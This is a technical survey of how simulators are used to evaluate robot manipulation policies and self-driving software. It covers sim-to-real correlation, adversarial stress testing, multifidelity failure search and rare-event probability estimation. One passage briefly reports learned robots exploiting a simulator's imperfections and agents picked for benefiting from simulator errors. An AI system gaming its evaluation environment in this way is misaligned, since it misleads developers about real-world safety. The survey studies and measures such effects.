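Robotics researchers have published many paired comparisons, partly because failed grasps are common and usually harmless. The control software, which they call a *policy*, is in most of this work a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The researchers run several policies on the same tasks in simulation and on real arms, then calculate the Pearson correlation, $r$, between the two sets of success rates.

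In 2024, SIMPLER introduced an approach that later work followed. Li and colleagues placed simulated objects in front of photographs of the real background. They aimed for a scene realistic enough to rank policies correctly rather than an exact copy of the real one.

Several newer simulators reconstruct the scene from a video and add a physics engine. PolaRiS does this in under an hour, with less than 20 minutes of human work. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process, and *DREAM* (2026) also tests policies in a reconstructed scene. *RoboWorld* (2026) instead uses a learned world model, as the Veo team did, and compares its results with a public leaderboard of real trials. *X2Real* (2026) follows one policy across many tasks. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tests three existing simulators, including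 SIMPLER, against the same real robots.

| Study | Policies | Size of the comparison | Correlation with real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (SIMPLER) | 6 | About 1,500 runs, including a second robot | 0.92 |
| Jain and colleagues (PolaRiS) | 4 | 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy in each of 6 settings | 0.90 on average, 0.81 at worst |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | 8 | More than 1,600 real runs on 5 tasks | 0.86 for one policy across altered scenes |
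| Ranawaka and colleagues (SimFoundry) | 5 | 7 tasks, with 3 to 5 policies on each | 0.91 on average |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | 5 | 1,115 real and 11,800 simulated runs | 0.40 (SIMPLER), 0.73 (VLA-Arena), 0.79 (REALM) |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | Simulated runs took 100 hours on a data-centre chip | 0.99 |
| *DREAM* | 3 | 2 tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 |
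| *X2Real* | 1 | Correlation taken across tasks | 0.96, or 0.74 with precision tasks included |

Most of these numbers are high, but several are based on very few data points. With three policies, simulated scores unrelated to the real ones would still give a correlation of 0.98 or more about 6% of the time, if the scores were normally distributed. A wide spread of ability among the policies also raises the correlation. SIMPLER's six policies included one saved at the start of its training, which would score near the bottom in almost any simulator. Li and colleagues themselves warn that $r$ does not account for this spread.

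These experiments also provide little information about rare failures. A policy that fails once in 100 runs and one that fails once in 1,000 would probably both pass all 20 of their real trials, and the results would then show no difference between them. Even for a policy that fails half the time, a success rate measured over 20 trials has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of AI agents that write code to control physical machines, reports that most results in that field have no paired real trials. It recommends that every report state whether any were run and, if so, how many.

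### Why ranking is easier than predicting a failure rate

A simulator that makes every policy look worse can still rank them correctly, because the shared error cancels when you compare two policies. If every simulated success rate were exactly half the real one, the correlation between simulated and real success rates would be 1, but a policy that really failed 10% of the time would appear to fail 55% of the time.

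Li and colleagues introduced a measure that looks only at ranking, the *mean maximum rank violation*. With $R_i$ as the real success rate of policy $i$ and $N$ policies,

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}\{\text{simulation orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}\}.$$

Swapping two policies in the ranking adds a small penalty if their real success rates are 80% and 78%, and a large one if they are 80% and 30%. A score of zero means the simulator made no swaps that matter. The results of Ranawaka and colleagues show how large the errors in simulated success rates can be even when the score is good. Each table cell gives the real success rate, then the simulated one.

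| Task | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | $r$, all policies tested | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes | 100%, 34% | 100%, 64% | 40%, 0% | 0.88 | 0 |
| Put a marker in a drawer | 48%, 4% | 60%, 20% | 32%, 0% | 0.92 | 0 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 40%, 40% | 92%, 88% | 28%, 28% | 0.995 | 0.008 |

A developer could use any of these rows to choose between π0 and π0.5, but the simulation would mislead them about how often π0 drops the dishes. π0 never failed in the real trials but failed 66% of the time in simulation.

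The error varies by task, so the developer can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. π0's simulated score is 66 points too low for the dishes and exactly right for the marker and cup. The direction of the error also varies between simulators. *DREAM*'s success rates are mostly 7 to 14 points too low, while those in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) are slightly too high. Correcting the error therefore requires real trials of the task in question, which statisticians can combine with many simulated runs through methods such as prediction-powered inference.

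A policy can also behave differently in simulation and reality even when its success rates are similar. In one *X2Real* task the policy succeeded in all the real runs and 80% of the simulated ones, but in different ways. In another it succeeded in 70% of the real runs and none of the simulated ones. *A Practical Recipe* therefore also compares what makes policies fail. On real robots, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes in layout. REALM reproduced that order, but in VLA-Arena changes in layout hurt performance far more than unfamiliar objects. An engineer relying on VLA-Arena would therefore have worked on layout changes first, although unfamiliar objects were the bigger problem on real robots.

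### When the system under test changes

SIMPLER's average correlation with real results was 0.92 for the policies of 2024 and 0.40 for the five newer ones in *A Practical Recipe*. The newer policies may not account for the whole drop, because the robot, tasks and disturbances also differed. However, Jain and colleagues also report that SIMPLER correlates poorly with real results for recent policies. They note that many newer policies use a camera on the robot's wrist, and a flat photograph pasted behind the scene cannot show how the view changes as the wrist moves.

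A new version can also fail for different reasons. Suppose a car fails in 50 of 1,000 scenarios in the costly simulator, and the cheap one catches 40 of them, all cases of misjudged gaps. The developers fix those 40. The remaining 10 failures come from glare on a camera lens, which the cheap simulator doesn't model, so its catch rate falls from 80% to zero even though the simulator hasn't changed. This happens faster when developers are better at using the cheap simulator to fix faults.

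Using the same simulator repeatedly adds a further bias. A developer who tries 50 versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best simulated score will tend to pick one that benefits from the simulator's errors. Training in simulation can introduce this bias more directly. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which robots learned to exploit a simulator's imperfections while navigating buildings.

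Researchers can partly adapt a new policy to the simulator. Jain and colleagues briefly retrain each policy on about 350 simulated demonstrations, mixed with its original training data, to adapt it to the simulated images. Their correlation of 0.90 depends on this step. When Ranawaka and colleagues ran PolaRiS without the step, which its designers consider essential, the correlation averaged only about 0.3, but they were testing a competitor to their own system. More retraining can also make the simulator a worse match for reality. In *A Practical Recipe*, 10 demonstrations per task gave the best match with real robots, while 20 made the policies' weaknesses in simulation less like their real ones.

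Retraining complicates safety testing because the retrained policy is a slightly different system from the original, so its rare failures may differ too. Unless the developer deploys the retrained version, some of the paired real trials have to use the version that customers will get.

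## Searching for failures with cheap and costly simulators

A cheap simulator can give the wrong failure rate for a system and still lead testers to failures that also occur in a costly simulator. Researchers have divided the search between the two in at least four ways: finding failures in the cheap simulator and transferring them to the costly one, passing information in both directions, tuning one simulator until it is fast but still accurate enough, and predicting which scenarios the cheap simulator can handle alone.

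### Turning the surroundings into an opponent

The transfer method builds on *adaptive stress testing*, which makes the system's surroundings a player in a game. A learning program controls things the system can't, such as a pedestrian's steps and the noise in a car's sensors, and improves by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give it this reward:

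$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is how far the run was from a failure, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability of the program's latest move $x$ in situation $s$. The distance $d$ distinguishes harmless runs by how close they came to a failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the logarithms steer the program toward likely failures.

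Suppose a pedestrian can cause a collision either with one sudden lunge, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance, or with three hesitations that each have a 1-in-20 chance. If the runs are otherwise equally likely, the penalty is 6.9 points for the lunge and 9.0 for the hesitations. The program therefore learns the lunge, which is eight times as likely. Without this penalty, it could learn to produce a failure that no system could prevent, such as an oncoming driver swerving across the line at the last moment.

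Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a near miss whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The program controlled the aircraft's manoeuvres except when the pilots were following an ACAS X instruction. It searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each, and found near misses in 18. In a comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none.

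### Search cheaply, then transfer

This kind of search can take tens of thousands of simulation steps to find one failure, which would mean several days in DriveSim. Koren and colleagues therefore search in a cheap simulator first and carry the result over with the *backward algorithm*:

1. Search the cheap simulator until a run fails, and record every move the program made.
2. Replay those moves in the costly simulator to get a sequence of situations.
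3. Start costly runs ten steps before the end of that sequence. The program now has to find only the last few moves, and it may depart from the recording.
4. When a batch of runs includes a failure, move the starting point four steps earlier. If the program uses up its allowance of batches without a failure, move the starting point earlier anyway.
5. After five moves in a row without a failure, reject the original failure as spurious. Otherwise continue until the runs start at the beginning of the scenario.

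The method saves time because most runs are short and begin when a collision is close. It can also handle small differences between simulators. For example, if the pedestrian has to step out a fraction of a second later in the costly simulator, the program can learn the new timing.

Koren and colleagues tried it on their crosswalk scenario with four simplifications. The table gives the number of simulation steps to the first failure.

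| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Costly simulator only | Costly steps after transfer | Costly steps if the program also keeps its cheap training | Cheap steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five times fewer time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Numbers rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No smoothing of noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
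| No simulated lidar | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

Whether transfer reduces total computation depends on how much a cheap step takes relative to a costly one. In the third row, the basic transfer saves 26,200 costly steps but uses 112,000 cheap ones, so it reduces the total only if a costly step takes over 4.3 times as much computation as a cheap one. In the last row, it does so even if both take the same amount. Keeping the training from the cheap simulator gave the best results in the table, but in other trials it found no failure where a fresh start did. Koren and colleagues suggest trying it first and starting afresh if it fails.

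The failures found by transfer were also more likely than those found by the costly-only search in all four cases. These results are encouraging, but they don't include the spread across repeated runs, and the DriveSim trial had no costly-only search for comparison.

### Passing information both ways

The backward algorithm doesn't use results from the costly runs to guide the cheap search, so the search can keep producing the same kind of spurious failure. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, let the program move back and forth between simulators.

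Their program counts how often it has tried each combination of situation and move, and treats a combination's outcome as known once it has enough samples. It starts in the cheapest simulator and moves up a level after ten known combinations in a row. If it then meets five unknown combinations in a row, and the cheaper simulator hasn't covered the current one either, it drops back down to explore there. It plans its moves using data from the most realistic simulator that has covered each combination, so results from costlier simulators correct those from cheaper ones. Finally, it checks every failure against the costliest simulator and discards any that could not happen there.

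The program also has a way to avoid repeating the same route to failure. Once it has converged on one route, it finds the point where its highest-rated move leads the second-highest by the widest margin, and lowers the reward for that move. This gradually makes the program more likely to try other routes.

Beard and Baheri tested the method on a four-by-four grid, where the program tried to intercept an agent on its way to a goal. In the costly simulator, an agent standing in a puddle had only a 20% chance of moving, while the cheap simulator ignored puddles. Early on, the search that used both simulators found up to six times as many failures per sample as the search that used only the costly one. This advantage disappeared as both searches converged.

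The grid has only 256 combinations of positions and five possible moves, so the program can count all 1,280 cases. Counting doesn't work for a real car, because its exact position and speed almost never recur, and Beard and Baheri acknowledge that their method works only for discrete problems. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) instead uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores from several simulators and uses that model to choose the next run.

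### Learning the simulator's settings

Many simulators can be cheap or costly to run, depending on their settings. *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) varies 16 settings of a commercial driving simulator, including how often it updates, the camera's range and whether objects cast shadows. Excluding the three continuous settings, there are 128,000 combinations.

SAVME treats each setting as a row of slot machines, one for each value (a *multi-armed bandit* problem). In every round, it runs one scenario twice, once at full quality and once with adjusted settings. The adjusted run counts as a win if it gives the same pass or fail result and takes no more than a fixed fraction of the full run's time. For each value, SAVME keeps the number of wins $w$ and losses $l$, draws a random number from the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+w,\,1+l)$, and uses the value with the highest draw. Values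 with a good record usually get the highest draw, but rarely tried values still have a chance. SAVME chooses the scenario's parameters in the same way, except that a win is a failure at full quality.

Schlichting and colleagues trained it for 500 rounds on eight situations taken from crashes involving autonomous vehicles. The system under test found obstacles with a camera and lidar, and braked.

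| Time limit for adjusted runs | Runs that found a failure | Average time, compared with full quality | Failures found per hour, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: random scenarios at full quality | 17% | 100% | 1 |
| 40% | 41% | 26% | 9.3 |
| 30% | 74% | 25% | 18.0 |
| 20% | 29% | 22% | 7.9 |

The 18-fold gain arose because runs were four times as fast and more than four times as likely to find a failure. Only the speedup comes from the simulator settings. Random scenarios are a weak baseline because a search at full quality could also have achieved much of the increase in failures found per run.

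Training takes extra time because every scenario runs twice, but SAVME overtook the baseline after 50 to 80 minutes. When the team reused the learned settings in two new situations, it found 50% to 100% more failures than when it learned them from scratch.

With the 30% limit, SAVME set the simulation to update twice a second instead of ten times. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels 5.6 metres between those updates. This was good enough for simple braking software, but it may hide the failures of a system that has to react faster. SAVME also learns each setting separately. It switched off bloom, the glow around bright lights, but then set the bloom level to high. That combination is harmless, but SAVME would have trouble detecting settings that are misleading only in combination.

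Two passes also count as agreement, so if failures were rare in training, settings that hid all of them would still produce agreement in nearly every round. Searching for failing scenarios at the same time reduces this risk.

### Predicting where the simulators agree

*SimFusion* selects which simulator should run each scenario, without changing the settings. The team first ran 592 scenarios in both a cheap and a costly simulator. They used the results to train a classifier that predicts how likely the two simulators are to give the same verdict, based on a scenario's parameters, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian.

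A genetic algorithm then proposes new scenarios by combining and altering the most dangerous ones so far. If the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the cheap simulator. Otherwise, it runs in the costly one. The danger score from that run guides the next proposals. At the end, the team takes the failures found in the cheap simulator, reruns them in the costly one, and counts only those that recur.

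They tested this on two driving stacks (complete sets of driving software), both of which also run on real research vehicles.

| Driving stack | Scenarios | Cheap simulator | Costly simulator | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini | Pedestrian crossing, cut-in | A simple one supplied with the stack | CARLA | 78.5% |
| FrenetiX | Motorway lane change | CommonRoad | BeamNG.tech | 62.3% |

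When the cheap and costly simulators gave the same result, it was usually a pass, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both. The cheap simulators ran only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the costly ones. The experiments took more than 27,000 simulations and about 480 hours. The team ran every method six times on each scenario, with equal search time. They also included a surrogate method, which predicts the danger score and skips the simulation when the prediction has high confidence. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures per run.

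| Scenario | Cheap only | Costly only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Cut-in | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| Motorway lane change | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

On average, SimFusion confirmed 2.1 times as many failures as the search that used only the costly simulator, and its searches used 31% fewer runs of that simulator (3,085 against 4,500). The search time excludes the reruns that confirmed the failures SimFusion found in the cheap simulator.

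The paper's experiment suggests that most of SimFusion's improvement came from using two simulators, rather than from the classifier the paper credits. When the team replaced the classifier with a random choice of simulator, SimFusion found only 17% more failures than that version for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. This implies that random choice found about 1.8 and 2.2 times as many failures as the costly-only search. Extra speed doesn't fully explain the improvement. In the cut-in scenario, SimFusion ran slightly fewer tests than the costly-only search and still confirmed 38% more failures.

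The classifier also has to save more time than its training takes. Collecting the paired runs for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. Spread over six three-hour searches, this raises the time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds, which is still good. For a single search of the pedestrian scenario, the time would be about 152 seconds, compared with 142 when searching with only the costly simulator. A developer who has to retrain the classifier for every software version might therefore save no time.

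SimFusion's most serious weakness is *missed failures*, which are real failures that the cheap simulator passes. The team took a sample of scenarios that had been run only in the cheap simulator and passed, and ran them in the costly one. In the pedestrian scenario 20% failed, and with FrenetiX 16% did. A missed failure also steers the genetic algorithm away from similar scenarios. Raising the 0.8 threshold would miss fewer failures but send more scenarios to the costly simulator. Whatever the threshold, a pass from the cheap simulator is poor evidence of safety until testers have rerun a sample of such passes in the costly one.

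### Signs of a search gone wrong

Testers can check for **spurious failures** by repeating the run in another simulator or on a test track. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) accept a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of their simulators, which they require to have equivalent capabilities. If only one simulator modeled glare, requiring all three to agree would discard every real failure that glare causes. Simulators can also share a mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a repeat on a test track.

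**Repeated failures** make a search look more productive than it is. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used adaptive stress testing to find 25 failures in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. The team then added a reward for paths unlike those already found. Of the next 25 failures, 15 were of the same kind, 4 involved the car braking too little, and 6 involved the second car getting too close to the first.

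Testers can check for repetition by grouping similar failures before counting them. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) first removes near-duplicates by comparing the last eight steps before each collision. It then describes each remaining run as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and groups similar sequences. About 200 distinct failures for each of two driving controllers fell into about 12 patterns. How evenly the failures are spread across groups also matters. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion found 94% of the known failure groups, compared with 60% for the costly-only search, but SimFusion's failures were more concentrated in a few groups.

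**Failures too unlikely to matter** are harder to recognise, because testers need a believable model of how other people behave. Lee and colleagues found a near miss in which one aircraft turned unusually fast while the other was descending steeply, and judged the combination very unlikely in practice. They added that sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots get an earlier warning that the simulator lacked.

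Ranking failures by likelihood can help identify the important ones. In one encounter, three aircraft received conflicting messages and all flew at the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The encounter's probability density was $5.8 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $1.0 \times 10^{-16}$ for another three-aircraft near miss. The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem and were working on it. SimFusion and SAVME do not account for likelihood in this way, so their users have to compare each failure with the exposure distribution afterwards.

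A related check asks whether the system could have avoided the failure. Humeniuk and colleagues discard a collision if the other car cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, which for a car behind at speed $v_f$ and a car ahead at speed $v_l$ is

$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_f t_r + \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2a} + 5 \text{ metres}.$$

They assume a reaction time $t_r$ of 0.2 seconds and braking $a$ of 5 metres per second squared. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second, the safe distance is 10 metres. With the 0.92-second reaction time of de Gelder and Op den Camp's model driver, it would be 28 metres. A collision after a cut-in at 20 metres therefore counts as the system's failure if the reaction time is 0.2 seconds, but as the other driver's fault if it is 0.92 seconds. Testers should report the assumption along with the number of failures.

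### Why the count is not a failure rate

The share of tests that end in failure depends on how a search chooses its runs, so it doesn't measure how often the system would fail in real use. In SimFusion's pedestrian experiment, confirmed failures made up about 20% of the tests in the costly-only search and 60% in SimFusion's, although the driving software and the range of scenarios were the same. Even among the six costly-only searches, the share ranged from 10% to 39%.

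Knowing the most likely failure doesn't put a useful limit on the total probability of failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that every other failure is at most as likely, which limits the probability of each one. But if the most likely failing run has a probability of one in a billion, a million others nearly as likely would bring the total to almost one in 1,000. The limit on each failure also holds only if the search found the most likely one, and Koren and colleagues warn that it can get stuck on a less likely one.

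Counts are more useful for comparing two systems under the same search. Lee and colleagues searched for encounters in which ACAS X had a near miss and its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and then for the reverse. They found 28 of the first kind and 39 of the second, which fits the lower risk for ACAS X in large random simulations. However, the 28 cases came from only 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22, so the counts only roughly indicate which system is safer and don't measure how safe either one is. To estimate a failure rate, testers can use importance sampling or a method such as the one in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024), which searches for failures and estimates their rate at the same time.

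## Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulator and then corrects for it. The tester draws runs from a *proposal distribution*, $q(x)$, instead of the exposure distribution, $p(x)$. Under the proposal, pedestrians might step out late, or sensors misread distances, far more often than in real use. Each run then counts in proportion to its *importance weight*, $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$. If the proposal makes a particular crash 1,000 times as likely as it really is, that crash counts as a thousandth of a failure. With $N$ runs drawn from $q$, the estimate is

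$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}\, w(x_i).$$

The estimate is right on average because $q$ cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\mathbb{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\, w(x)\big] = \int \mathbb{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx = \int \mathbb{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\,p(x)\,dx = P_{\text{fail}}.$$

This works only if $q(x)$ is above zero for every failing $x$ that can happen in real use (the *support condition*). If the proposal never generates a pedestrian who turns back halfway, the estimate leaves out every crash that starts that way, and reweighting cannot correct the omission.

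The ideal proposal would draw nothing but failures, each in proportion to its real probability:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{\mathbb{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\,p(x)}{P_{\text{fail}}}.$$

Every weight would then equal $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single run would give the exact answer with zero variance. Testers can't sample from this distribution directly, because its formula contains the unknown $P_{\text{fail}}$ and because they don't know which $x$ fail without running them. In practice, they try to approximate it.

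### A worked example

Suppose a car's safety depends on one number $X$, the size of a sensor error, which follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The car crashes if $X$ exceeds 4.265, so the failure probability is one in 100,000. For the proposal, take the same bell curve and move its centre to 4.265. Half of all runs now crash, and the weight of a run is

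$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4.265)^2/2}} = e^{\,9.095 - 4.265x}.$$

Four runs might look like this:

| Sensor error | Result | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | pass | 0 |
| 4.3 | crash | 0.000097 |
| 4.5 | crash | 0.000041 |
| 5.0 | crash | 0.000005 |

Their average is 3.6 in 100,000, which is already the right order of magnitude. Plain Monte Carlo would almost certainly have returned zero.

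The number of runs needed depends on how much the contributions vary. The relative variance of a single run is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbb{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\,w(x)^2\big]}{P_{\text{fail}}^2} - 1 = \frac{e^{4.265^2}\,\Phi(-8.53)}{10^{-10}} - 1 \approx 4.8,$$

where $\Phi(-8.53)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −8.53. The relative standard error of $N$ runs is therefore $\sqrt{4.8/N}$, and about 480 runs bring it down to 10%. Plain Monte Carlo needs 10 million.

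The centre doesn't have to be exactly right. Moving it only to 2 would raise the requirement to about 10,000 runs, and overshooting to 6 would raise it to about 2,100. But the example assumes the tester already knows where the failures are, and finding them is the hard part with a real simulator.

### Learning the proposal in rounds

The *cross-entropy method* learns a proposal by aiming at easier failures first. It is named after the measure of mismatch that it minimises between its proposal and the ideal one. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used it to test driving software. In outline:

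1. Start with the exposure distribution as the proposal.
2. Draw a batch of runs and give each a continuous safety score, such as the lowest time to collision.
3. Set a temporary failure threshold that only the most dangerous runs cross, for example the worst 10%. Once that threshold would be stricter than the real one, use the real one.
4. Fit a new proposal to the runs that crossed it, using their importance weights.
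5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold is the real one, then draw fresh runs from the final proposal for the estimate.

In the sensor example, the worst 10% of runs in the first batch have errors above 1.28, with an average of about 1.76. That average becomes the centre of the second proposal. The worst 10% of runs in the second batch have errors above 3.04, and refitting moves the centre to about 3.32. In the third batch, more than 10% of the runs exceed 4.265, so the method uses the real threshold, and the final centre is about 4.48. With 1,000 runs per batch, learning the proposal takes 3,000 runs, and the estimate takes about 480 more.

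Without the weights in step 4, each new proposal would be fitted to the failures most common under the previous proposal's distorted distribution, instead of the failures most likely in real use.

### Splitting a rare event into common steps

*Splitting* leaves the exposure distribution alone. It divides the path to a failure into levels, such as two cars coming within 20 metres of each other, then within 10, then touching. Since a run has to pass each level to reach the next,

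$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(L_1)\,P(L_2 \mid L_1)\cdots P(L_m \mid L_{m-1}).$$

Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, apply this to two self-driving cars in the outer lanes of a three-lane road that both decide to move into the same gap in the middle. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Start $N$ runs and continue each one until it reaches the first level or ends.
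2. Record the share that reached the level.
3. Discard the other runs and copy the successful ones until there are $N$ again.
4. Continue each copy from the moment its original reached the level. New random events make the copies go different ways.
5. Repeat for every level and multiply the shares.

If 120 of 1,000 runs reach a level, Zaker and colleagues' copying rule turns each into 8, making 960, then picks 40 of the 120 at random for one more copy each to bring the total back to 1,000.

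Suppose there are five levels, each with a true probability of 0.1, and the recorded shares are 0.11, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.09. Their product is 1.07 in 100,000, against a true value of one in 100,000. If the runs were independent, the relative variances of the five shares would add up to

$$5 \times \frac{1-0.1}{0.1N} = \frac{45}{N},$$

so a 10% standard error would take 4,500 runs per level, or 22,500 in all. That is far more than 480 but over 400 times fewer than plain Monte Carlo. The real figure is somewhat higher, because copies share a past and so are not independent.

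If a run has no randomness after its start, copying it doesn't help because every copy repeats the original. Testers instead make small random changes to the inputs and keep a change only if the run stays beyond the current level, using an acceptance rule that preserves the exposure distribution. Engineers call this *subset simulation*. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats it as the same method as *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which sets the levels as the runs are scored, for example at the score that the most dangerous 10% have reached. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) shows that some versions give estimates that are correct on average even though the levels depend on the runs.

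The score has to reflect real progress towards a failure. A car that fails to detect a cyclist may keep a comfortable distance until a second before the crash, so splitting would tend to discard that run early. The estimate is zero if there is a level that no run reaches.

### Which method fits

Importance sampling suits problems in which a few known quantities cause the failures. The tester must be able to calculate both $p(x)$ and $q(x)$, but the simulator only has to accept inputs and return a result. The final runs are independent, so they can run in parallel on any number of machines.

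Splitting works well for long runs in which many small random events add up, because it needs no proposal distribution or importance weights. Zaker and colleagues chose it because these weights become unreliable when there are many random inputs. The simulator must be able to save a run partway and restart it from there, which may be difficult with commercial software or real hardware in the loop.

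Plain Monte Carlo is the better choice when failures aren't very rare. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) found that it was more efficient in a simple two-dimensional test problem when the failure probability was above about one in 1,000.

### O'Kelly's highway experiment

Published speed-ups depend heavily on the baseline. O'Kelly and colleagues simulated about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California, with the car under test among five others. They trained the other drivers to imitate real drivers in traffic recordings. Each run used random starting positions, angles and speeds, along with 404 randomly drawn numbers that set the other drivers' style. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

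The experiments covered one driving program that relied on lidar and another that also used rendered camera images. The table gives the lidar program's estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors.

| Threshold | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Plain, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
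| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

Importance sampling cut the standard error by a third to a half at the two strictest thresholds, but did not reduce it at the 0.20 threshold, where about one run in 500 was dangerous.

These comparisons leave out the runs used to learn the proposal, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. Using all 600,000 runs for plain Monte Carlo would have given a standard error of about 4.6 per million at 0.14, roughly half of what importance sampling achieved. Importance sampling did better on the camera-based program, where learning took only 20,000 runs. A further 50,000 runs gave a standard error of 18 per million at that program's strictest threshold, compared with 46 for plain sampling.

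O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method produces 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain Monte Carlo, and a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over real-world driving. Much of that speed-up comes from computing speed, since their simulator ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. The statistical gain was modest partly because they had to keep the proposal close to the exposure distribution so that the weights stayed stable with so many random inputs.

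The same group later used adaptive importance sampling to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system made by Comma AI, without examining its internal workings (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*).

### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha and colleagues' method replaces the hard levels of splitting with a gradually increasing penalty on safe runs. It uses the slope of the safety score to move runs towards failure. It also uses a neural network (the normalizing flow of the exposure studies) to reshape the space so that successive stages overlap more. This overlap matters because the method estimates the ratio between each stage and the next, and those estimates are unreliable when the stages overlap little.

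Each method used the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000, and every experiment was repeated ten times. The table shows the typical error as a percentage of the true failure probability.

| System | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill (MountainCar) | 1.6 in 100,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 in 100,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
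| Rocket landing, second design | 24 in 100,000 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing game, first driver | about 2.5 in 100,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing game, second driver | about 0.95 in 100,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

To match neural bridge sampling, plain Monte Carlo would need about 100 times as many runs for the first rocket and about 8 times as many for the second racing driver. Splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo on MountainCar, where the failures occupy a thin, curved region that is hard to explore with small random changes to the inputs.

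None of these systems is a road vehicle, and the racing game's graphics engine provides no gradient, so the team had to approximate one with a statistical model. Even so, the racing results show why an average score is a poor guide to safety. The two drivers averaged 903 and 899 points, but the first was more than twice as likely to have a disastrous run of 150 points or fewer.

### Dense reinforcement learning

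The largest speed-ups come from changing very little of the traffic's natural behavior. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) let almost all the surrounding traffic behave naturally and altered only selected vehicles at critical moments. This suits road crashes because those involving only one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal injuries in US traffic crashes in 2018.

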